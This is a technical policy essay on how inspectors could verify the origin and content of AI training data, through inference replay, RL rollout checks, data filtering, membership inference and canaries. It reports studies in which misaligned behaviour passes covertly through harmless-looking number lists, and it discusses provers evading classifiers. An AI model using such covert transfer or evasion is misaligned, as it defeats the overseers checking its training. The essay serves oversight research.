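An inspector who has the generator's weights can test a log entry by rerunning the recorded prompt with the recorded settings, but the output often differs even when the entry is accurate. Models usually choose tokens partly at random. Even without that randomness, rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the text then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and produced 80 different answers.

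The main methods run the declared text through the model in a single pass and check it token by token, so one difference doesn't invalidate the comparison for every later token. A model also typically processes finished text three to five times faster than it generates new text.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the prover's software records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding affects less than small ones, and compresses them into 258 bytes. At that rate, the records for the 8 trillion synthetic tokens prepared for Arcee AI's Trinity would take up about 65 terabytes, or a few large hard disks.

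The inspector recalculates the values and counts how many differ substantially. When Ong and colleagues used the correct model and prompt on various chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed. At least 67 differed with an altered prompt, and at least 125 with the wrong model. They set the limit at 38 and made no errors in their tests. They chose this limit after studying some of the same results, so the perfect score slightly overstates the method's accuracy, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They expect slight fine-tuning of the generator to be much harder to detect.

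This method has a serious weakness when used to enforce a rule on approved generators. Karvonen and colleagues explain that matching values show that the model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. Text from a banned generator or a person would also produce matching values if the approved model had processed it.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the generator chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. Most modern software then adds some random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

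total for a token = its score + T × its random number

T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. With the recorded seed, the inspector can recreate the random numbers and see which token the generator should have chosen. Suppose the highest total is 7.2. If the declared token's total is 7.1, rounding could explain the choice, but if it is 3.0, the generator almost certainly didn't choose that token in the declared way.

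Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of an honest prover's tokens matched exactly. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, with false alarms limited to 1%, 100 to 500 tokens were usually enough to reveal a wrong seed or a version of the model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The main experiments changed a model's settings or precision instead of substituting another model. But text from a different model should be at least as easy to catch as text with the wrong seed, because its tokens would be unrelated to the recorded random numbers.

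A rephrased web page is often only a few hundred tokens long, so inspectors might have to pool several pages to detect a small change. They would then know that something was wrong with the group, but not which page had the problem.

Differences between honest set-ups also make the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for different chips, they could no longer reliably detect a small change in the 30-billion-parameter model's sampling temperature. One honest implementation of that model behaved so differently that they left it out of the main comparison. They haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

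### Can the match be exact?

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that much of this apparent randomness comes from missing records. The rounding depends on the hardware, the software versions, how the model is split across chips, and how many requests the chips process together. When all of these were fixed, repeated runs gave bit-identical results at full speed. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

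Most of these conditions stay the same throughout a run, so developers would have to record little more than the number of simultaneous requests at each step. Inspectors don't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

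Checking a sample of 3,200 outputs would probably expose a prover that had falsified even 0.1% of its records. If each output were 6,000 tokens long and the model used 100 billion parameters per token, the check would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, or roughly an hour on one H100 running efficiently. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do it in a day, but that imitating another chip would probably require at least ten times as many.

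The results are limited to NVIDIA chips, and the imitation software doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the model for each token. Most frontier models use this design. Still, exact matching looks like the best available test of whether the declared model generated the data, provided the developer kept the right records.

All these methods require the generator's weights, which its owner may not want to share. Inspectors could work in a trusted cluster, or the owner could provide cryptographic proofs. Ong and colleagues estimate that an early cryptographic system would need about 23 days to prove one 2,000-token answer. Newer designs prove less. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the owner commits to a model and proves, for selected requests, that the recorded values stayed close enough to what that model would produce. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs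 that cover a sample of a model's layers, in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Even a perfect match between a text and a model identifies only the model that generated the text. When a model is prompted to rephrase a web page, the content comes from the original page, so inspectors would have to trace that page too.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at each task while it is still being trained, so there is no finished corpus to trace. These attempts come from a long series of checkpoints, and an inspector needs to know which checkpoint generated each one.

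Decentralised training projects have had to address part of this problem because they train on attempted solutions generated on strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Contributors' machines generated the attempts, trusted machines checked a sample of them, and a central cluster updated the model. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so an inspector who replayed only the updates would miss most of the computation.

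| What the project checked | How it checked | What an inspector would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model | TOPLOC values from the declared checkpoint | Whether that checkpoint wrote the attempt |
| The choice of tokens | Whether an unusual number of tokens were ones the model considered unlikely, a sign that a smaller model wrote them | How often this test is wrong |
| The end of the attempt | Whether it reached the maximum length or ended at a plausible point | Whether the developer left out other attempts |
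| The task | A seed calculated from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions | Whether the agreement allows the task |
| The reward | Whether the reported number was within set limits | Whether the reward was correct |

Recording the TOPLOC values slowed generation by only about 1%, and verification usually finished within a minute. The project expelled contributors whose work failed. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes another decentralised system that also uses separate machines to verify attempts before a central trainer uses them. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the system records a 4-byte summary of the model's internal values for each token to rule out attempts from outdated or modified checkpoints.

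Both projects protect a trusted trainer from untrusted contributors, but an inspector can't trust the trainer either. The most important gap is the reward, because it determines which attempts the update favours. A developer could use genuine attempts and still teach the model something undeclared by changing their scores. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen) shows that malicious participants can harm other participants' models through the answers they share.

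For mathematics and programming, an inspector could recalculate the reward by comparing the answer with the correct one or running the program's tests. If a model does the grading, the inspector could rerun it just as they would rerun a generator. Human ratings and responses from live websites can't be reproduced, so the developer would have to save them when they were collected, and the inspector would need separate evidence that they were genuine.

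The choice of tasks can also greatly affect what a model learns. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved on one set of mathematics problems, but improved much more when they kept only the problems it had solved in one to four of eight attempts before training. The INTELLECT-2 software also discarded problems during training if every attempt at them got the same score. An inspector would therefore need the original task list, the filtering rules, and all the attempts, including discarded ones.

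With these records, an inspector could pick a step at random, confirm that the declared checkpoint generated the attempts, recalculate the rewards, and replay the update to check that it produces the next checkpoint. Each part of this procedure exists in some form, but none of these projects has combined them to check a trainer that might be lying. The exact-matching results don't yet cover the update, where some standard software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

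### Recognising a generator without records

If the records are missing or false, inspectors could try to identify the model from the style of its text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of the differences between the models' answers remained after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised them.

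The classifier in that experiment had only five models to choose from. An inspector may face hundreds of public models and some secret ones, and a classifier trained on only five will attribute a sixth model's text to one of those five. Style is therefore better for testing a specific claim than for identifying an unknown source. If a developer says that an approved Qwen model wrote a million passages and most of them look like Claude's, inspectors have a good reason to ask for the logs.

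A student model can also pick up its teacher's style. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the teacher from a list of candidates using only the student's output. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but students copied their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives. A match in style is weaker evidence of a violation than a match in the training data, because the student may have learned the style from chatbot text on the open web.

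AI companies have had more success by examining their own customers' accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and other technical traces, sometimes with confirmation from industry partners. An agreement could give inspectors access to such records, which would show what a developer collected but not whether it trained a model on that data. There would be no such records if the developer had downloaded the model that generated the data and run it privately.

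### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspectors may need to know which model generated a dataset even if they find nothing objectionable in it, because data that looks harmless can still pass on that model's traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although no animal was mentioned in the training data.

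The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. A model trained to misbehave passed on some of that behaviour through lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The teacher and student generally had to start from the same weights. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano didn't reliably affect a Qwen model, for example. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If the teacher has taken one small training step from the shared starting weights, and the student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, the student's weights will also move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. This holds whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers only tiny steps, so it doesn't show how large the effect will be in ordinary training.

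An inspector who read the lists would find only numbers, and a filter for references to owls or misconduct would pass them all. A rule about the data's origin could still catch the problem, because the log would identify the model that wrote the lists. The log would need to include the complete prompt as well as the model's name. The teacher model that was prompted to love owls had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so a hash of its weights would have matched an approved GPT-4.1 nano. Inspectors could rerun the model with the logged prompt to help confirm that the developer hadn't left part of it out.

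Forethought raises a related concern about data generated partway through training by someone with access to the unfinished model. It suggests that companies treat such data with extra caution and add it only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. An agreement could go further and require the model that generates the data to have a different starting point from the model trained on it. That would block most of the transfer Cloud and colleagues observed, but it would also ban reinforcement learning, in which a model always learns from its own output.

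## Can inspectors confirm that a corpus leaves out a restricted domain?

An agreement could limit a common kind of data, as in the suggested 5% limit on code, or ban nearly all data on a rare subject, such as hazardous biology. Inspectors can check a limit by measuring the data's share of a modest random sample, but to check a ban they have to search for a few documents that could be anywhere in the corpus.

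### Measuring a common domain

Scher would check the 5% rule by establishing which data trained the model and then classifying it as code or non-code. The rule is measured in tokens, and a program can be much longer than a web page, so inspectors should sample tokens at random and look at the text around each one. If they sample 4,000 tokens and find that 5% belong to code, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points. If the true share were 8%, a sample of that size would almost never show less than 6%.

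Checking a corpus for code is easier than estimating how much of it is AI-generated, because people can usually recognise code by looking at it. Inspectors can compare a classifier's results with their own reading to see how much code it misses and how much prose it wrongly flags.

Defining code would probably cause more trouble than the statistics. Counting tokens works for a programming tutorial, since only the program lines count as code. But negotiators would still have to decide whether spreadsheet formulas and web page markup are code. If 4% of a corpus is plainly code and another 3% is disputed, whether the developer complied depends on the definition.

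### Searching for a rare one

Suppose a fraction p of the documents is forbidden. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is:

chance of missing them all = (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, n has to be about 3 ÷ p.

| Forbidden share | Documents to sample |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

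Reading 3 million documents at one minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. In a corpus of a billion documents, one in a million is 1,000 documents, and 1,000 reasoning examples were enough to nearly double a model's score in a mathematics competition. So inspectors who read only as many documents as is practical could easily miss a dataset large enough to affect a model's abilities.

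Software has to screen every document, and false alarms become the main problem. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 1,000 forbidden ones, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The classifier would flag 950 forbidden documents and about a million permitted ones. Reading all the flagged documents would take about eight years of full-time work, and only about one in a thousand of them would be forbidden.

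A second, slower classifier could review the flagged documents. If it also catches 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 900 forbidden and 10,000 permitted documents remain, which one person could read in about five weeks. Together, the two classifiers would have missed roughly 100 forbidden documents. This estimate optimistically assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, when they will often misclassify the same pages.

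A developer can delete everything the first classifier flags, including any harmless pages, and lose only 0.1% of its corpus, but an inspector can't treat a million flags as a million violations. An agreement could therefore require developers to delete whatever an agreed classifier flags. Inspectors would run the same classifier on the final corpus, and any flag would be a breach, whether or not the page was dangerous. This would check that the developer had used the filter, which is much easier than proving that the subject is absent. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much dangerous ability the filter removes from the model, and how much harmless ability is lost with it.

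### What filtering does to a model

The most detailed public test comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. Software looks for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from research papers on the subject. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus. About 92% of the web documents passed at this point.
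2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

The researchers also tried a cruder version that skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more of the terms. To measure the effect, they used questions whose answers are safe to publish but related to dangerous work. In one format, the model picks one of four answers shown together. In the other, it rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, so it can't find the right one by comparison. Guessing would score 25% in both formats.

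| | No filter | Term list only | Term list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed in the main stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed in the last stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazard-related questions, answers shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

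Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing in the harder format and roughly halfway to that level in the easier one, with little or no loss of general ability. In tests, the term list found 98% of the targeted documents. But in the more varied test, over half of the documents it flagged were harmless, although more than a third of the test documents were on the targeted subject. In an ordinary web corpus, where the subject is much rarer, a larger share of the flagged documents would be harmless. Even the mildest filter tested, which had a stricter threshold for removal, removed 0.94% of the web documents, or nearly 4 million. Inspectors could not read that many, so a rule based on deletion looks more practical than one based on judging each page.

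Building the two-stage filter and screening the whole corpus with it added only 0.83% to the computation used for training. Most of that went into building the filter, so an inspector who already had one would need about 0.25% of the training computation.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested filters that remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chosen filter reduced a model's score on hazard-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. More aggressive filtering reduced performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

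Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier as filters. They compared all but one, which only matched names from a list, on documents that an AI model had written for the test. The best was a large model working from written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Yet when they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged in the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered data performed slightly better on the hazardous subjects than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Inspectors should therefore test a classifier on real documents of the kinds they expect to find, and check how a model trained on the filtered data performs on the restricted subjects.

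Filters can also work on smaller pieces than whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests the removal of individual tokens, which could spare the harmless parts of a mixed page, using medicine as the filtered subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to reach the same level in medicine, and the effect was stronger in larger models. That is encouraging for an agreement, but it also shows that a filter could severely weaken models in a useful field if negotiators drew its boundary badly.

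These results are about knowledge and may not carry over to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without such documents. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers on how AI systems could deceive people, but such a ban might remove a model's knowledge of the techniques and still leave it with a tendency to deceive.

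### Biological sequences and tiers of data

Some AI models learn from genetic and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, review what happened when developers left viruses out of the training data. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, which models genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) and performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, and its predictions improved even for viral sequences it hadn't seen. So leaving out the data had worked, but anyone with the model and the missing data could undo at least part of the effect.

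A ban on biological sequences can be easier to check than a ban on text because public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. Inspectors can compare the declared data with a list of excluded organisms, though they would still need to test unlabelled sequences for similarity to known ones.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, so that restrictions would apply only to a small part of biology:

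| Level | Data it covers, in general terms |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits, such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits, such as how easily a virus spreads, for families likely to infect people |
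| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms |

The levels would apply to new data before its general release. At the higher levels, approved researchers would bring their software to a secure facility and take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, though not for large AI training runs. The facility's access logs would give inspectors a record that the developer did not write, which would help when they have to search for something rare.

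Negotiators couldn't copy the table into a treaty unchanged. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses for further testing. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous in training data than its sequence alone, but some models predict viral fitness from sequences. They also want restrictions lifted for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so a list of restricted data would sometimes have to change within days.

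Tiers also can't remove data that is already public from circulation. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that third parties can fine-tune a model on data its developer excluded if that data is still on the web. Jassi Pannu, who helped design the levels, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so developers who exclude viral data are making their best guess. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological questions a model should refuse, recommends a similar division for text, with one class of content removed from pre-training data and another available to verified scientists under institutional oversight.

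### Can a model learn the subject anyway?

A capable model might work out forbidden knowledge from permitted material. Scher and Thiergart think this could make filtering ineffective for advanced AI. The experiments so far can't settle the question, because we can infer little about a model that can do original research from a 6.9-billion-parameter model that fails a quiz. Filtering has a stronger effect in larger models, which is some evidence against the worry, but that result comes from models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters. For now, a clean corpus is a reason to expect a model to have less of the hazardous knowledge, but inspectors would still have to test the model.

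Users can also supply the missing knowledge after training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. They argue that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also restrict which documents the model searches and open sensitive collections only to trusted users. Neither point offers much reassurance about a state that has both the documents and the model. A domain ban is therefore better suited to keeping dangerous help from the public than to stopping a government from building a capability itself.

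Fine-tuning is a more serious problem. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid a safeguard added after training. But by the usual estimate, fine-tuning on 300 million tokens took only about 1/800 of the computation at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can do this much fine-tuning could do more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the research dataset they used, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. A small group might not be able to afford that, but a state could.

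The boundary of a restricted domain is also hard to draw, because the same paper can help a vaccine developer and a weapons programme, and a classifier has only the paper as input. In discussing filters for what people ask AI models, Scher and Thiergart note that a rule against all content on cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than one against content used for attacks. The same should hold for training data, because a broad topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose. Negotiators therefore face a trade-off between making a rule easy to check and sparing most legitimate work, and tiers are an attempt to get some of both.

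Context can clear up some of the doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a conversation classifier that wrongly flagged discussions of current events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Inspectors could similarly check a flagged page in a corpus alongside others from the same website.

A prover might also disguise forbidden data. Baker and colleagues mention biological sequences as an example. They suggest using statistical checks for malicious data and having a capable AI model look for anything odd. These checks should work best against large amounts of strange-looking material, but could miss a small amount that resembles ordinary text. An agreement could at least put the burden on the prover by listing the permitted formats and languages and rejecting anything the classifier can't read.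 The language list matters because O'Brien and colleagues built and tested their filter on mostly English text, so it could miss a Russian or Chinese paper on a restricted subject.

### From a developer's filter to an inspector's

Developers already filter some hazardous material. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reported removing harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of an open model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies are so secretive that outsiders can't know whether they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Scher adds that outside parties typically don't verify such filtering, even for child sexual abuse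 material.

Scher and Thiergart judge that leaving out dangerous information would be moderately easy to do and harder to verify. A developer mostly wants to catch hazardous pages that a web scraper picked up by accident, and nobody wrote those pages to get past the filter. An inspector, however, has to assume that the prover knows how the classifier works and has chosen its data to evade it, which is part of why verification is harder. A detection rate measured on ordinary web pages may therefore greatly overstate how much an inspector would catch.

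The prover also shouldn't set the standard. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a domestic scheme in which government agencies set it and auditors check how developers apply it. Rival states would have to agree on both the classifier and its threshold, since O'Brien and colleagues could more than halve the share of documents removed in the last stage by changing the threshold alone. The inspectors would then run the classifier in a trusted cluster on the final version of the corpus, whose hash the prover had declared. They wouldn't need the pages the developer had discarded, because a ban concerns only what remains in the corpus.

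Inspectors could estimate how much the classifier misses by mixing known examples into a copy of the corpus and counting how many it finds. If it found 950 out of 1,000, they could be fairly confident that it catches about 95% of documents like those. It might do worse on material the inspectors hadn't thought of, so some of the examples should come from specialists who had no part in building the classifier.

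The examples are themselves sensitive. Scher and Thiergart warn that defining dangerous knowledge before training risks spreading it, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the documents they had removed. A list of forbidden nuclear topics could show a rival which facts a government considers most important. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting the inspectors' classifier with the same trusted clusters or secure hardware that protect the prover's data. The prover could then check what information leaves the secure system, but could not examine the classifier.

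## What can a finished model reveal about its training data?

Inspectors may have a finished model but no trustworthy record of how the prover trained it, as with most models built before an agreement takes effect. Without the corpus, they can't sample or classify the training data, and without checkpoints, they can't use the memorisation tests that compare one stage of training with the next. They can still measure how the finished model responds to texts they choose. Most methods for doing this need the probability the model assigns to each token. Inspectors can calculate it from the weights, but most chatbot services don't show it.

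### Was this document in the corpus?

Membership inference means working out whether a model was trained on a particular item. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) first studied it as a threat to privacy, since just knowing that a hospital's dataset includes someone's record can reveal something about that person.

The simplest way to test whether a language model trained on a document is to measure its loss on that document. A low loss suggests that it did, but may only mean that the text is easy to predict, like a standard software licence. Some versions of the test therefore use only the least predictable tokens. Another, called Zlib after a compression library, compares the loss with the size of the compressed text, because repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress.

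In a stronger test, the tester trains many reference models similar to the suspect one, some with the document and some without it. If the loss on the document is usually about 2.9 in the first group and 3.1 in the second, a suspect model with a loss of 2.91 was probably trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried this on an unusually large scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models in most tests.

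Researchers usually grade these tests by how often they rank a random training document above a random unused one, so guessing would score 50%. When Hayes and colleagues trained models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the best score was 69.9%, for a model with 85 million parameters. The score for the largest model was only 55.3%. Repetition makes detection easier. For one small model, the score was 62.0% after a single pass through its corpus and 74.4% after two passes through half as much text. No inspector could afford to train 128 reference models for a frontier system, and training them would also require a good idea of what else was in the corpus.

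*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer published the training data, to compare 18 tests that require less computation. The study matched the training documents and the unused ones by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best tests, including Zlib, which dates from 2021, averaged 68%.

Worked solutions to school mathematics problems were much easier to detect than ordinary web pages. The better tests averaged 90% on the solutions, compared with 62% on the web pages. On the newer OLMo 3, the five best tests scored at least 95% on a similar set of problems. This matters for an agreement because checks on a training transcript would probably miss a small set of such solutions. But inspectors can test only examples they already have, so they couldn't find a set that the prover had kept secret.

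Fine-tuning data often leaves a clearer trace than pre-training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) examines the tokens a model predicts wrongly, where training may still have raised the probability of the correct token. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method identified 66.3% of the training passages with a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

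Detection rates vary a lot between datasets. At the same false positive rate, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) detected 53% of the medical questions and answers used to fine-tune one model, but only 15% of the synthetic documents used to fine-tune another. Repetition can't explain the first model's higher rate, because it trained on its records only twice, while the second trained on its documents ten times.

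### Tests that detected dates

Some earlier papers reported scores of about 80% on pre-training data, but they usually counted text from before a model's cut-off date as training data and newer text as unused. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that a popular test was detecting the age of the text. It scored about 70% at telling old Wikipedia passages from new ones, and still scored about 70% when the team replaced the old passages with others from the same period that the model had never trained on. When the used and unused passages all came from the same period, the score fell to about 50%.

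*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) made the same point by separating the two groups without using the model. A simple classifier can often do this, for instance because newer articles mention newer events.

A mismatch can also hide real training data. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their two groups, scores moved by as much as 42 percentage points. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the basic loss test's score by 29 points and lowered the Zlib test's by 31. An inspector with badly chosen comparison documents could therefore accuse an innocent prover or clear a guilty one.

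### Why a low loss isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better comparison documents wouldn't solve the problem. To prove that a model trained on a document, an accuser has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave as it does if the developer had left the document out. Measuring that probability, the false positive rate, directly would mean retraining the model without the document. A government might have the computing power to do this, but it would lack the rest of the training data.

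The obvious substitutes for retraining have their own problems. Articles from just before and just after a model's cut-off date are similar, but neither group was in the corpus if the developer collected that source much earlier. No outside developer could have trained on a book's unpublished drafts, but they are still a flawed comparison because publishing the book changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better than a rejected name, because its corpus would contain reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about him.

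An accused developer can also point to the test's mistakes. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often flag unused items that closely resemble training items. That objection may matter less under an agreement than in a copyright case. An inspector enforcing a restricted domain mainly wants to know whether the model trained on the subject, and a document that closely resembles a forbidden one may be forbidden too, though it could also be a permitted summary.

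Niu and colleagues prove that an imperfect comparison raises the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the actual distribution of scores and the one a perfect comparison would give. If that distance were 0.1, a test with a nominal rate of 5% could have a true rate as high as 15%. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues try to correct the mismatch in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026). They learn how a test's scores vary with the type of text among documents known to be unused, predict how unused documents more like the training data would score, and allow for error. The correction can fail if the training data is unlike any of the available documents, and an accused state could always claim that it was.

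Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound: random strings planted in advance, traces of watermarked data, and a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage. Word-for-word reproduction is convincing but hard to get. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their test flagged most strongly as one model's training data, 713 of which were correctly flagged. They estimated that reproducing even the easiest of those 713 would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

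### Testing a whole collection

Weak evidence from single documents can add up, as it does for detectors of AI-written text. Pooling documents to test whether a model trained on a whole collection is called dataset inference. The version that Maini and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. The tester collects suspect documents and similar ones that the model can't have trained on, and splits each group in half.
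2. Using the first halves, the tester runs many membership tests and trains a simple model to find out which of them work for this kind of text.
3. Using the second halves, the tester combines the tests into one score per document and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

With 1,000 passages, this test correctly identified every part of the Pile as training data in models trained on that corpus, and it raised no false alarms when neither group of passages had been used. But Maini and colleagues counted a result as positive if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, which is weak grounds for accusing a state.

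Niu and colleagues tested collections of 100 scientific papers, where a model had trained on half the papers in each collection. Their test almost always detected that the model had used part of the collection. When they tried to list the individual papers, while keeping wrongly listed papers to 10% of the list, they found fewer than a tenth of the ones the model had used. So inspectors might establish that a prover used a collection without being able to say which parts. Detection is also less reliable if the prover used only a little of the collection. With the synthetic documents, the test detected at least 96.7% of collections that were half training data, but at most 26.2% of those that were one-tenth training data.

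The comparison documents are the hardest part to obtain, because few owners set any aside. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) has a model write imitations of the suspect documents, then corrects for differences between real and generated text. An agreement could do better by arranging for documents to be set aside in advance. For example, a secure facility for restricted biological data could withhold a random tenth of every dataset, even from approved researchers. Random selection would make the withheld and released parts comparable, and the Harry Potter problem would mostly disappear because neither part would be on the open web.

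### Planting canaries

Hausenloy and colleagues propose canary tokens mainly as labels marking documents for developers to remove. If the publisher chose a token at random, it can also be used to test a finished model with a known false positive rate.

Suppose a laboratory adds a random nine-digit number to a web page, in a part of the code that crawlers collect but readers don't see. An inspector later measures the model's loss on that number and on 999 other random numbers, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model didn't train on the page, nothing distinguishes the real number from the others, so it is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. With N possible strings, an inspector who treats a place in the first k as evidence of training has:

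false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

The string would therefore rank in the first 10 out of 1,000 by chance at most 1% of the time, regardless of how the developer trained the model or what else was in the corpus. It should be meaningless, so that nobody has a reason to repeat it elsewhere.

A string that appears once in a huge corpus may leave almost no trace, so publishers would need to plant many such strings, known as canaries. If an inspector found that 17 of 20 independent canaries ranked in the better half of their lists, the probability of getting at least that many by chance would be about 0.13%.

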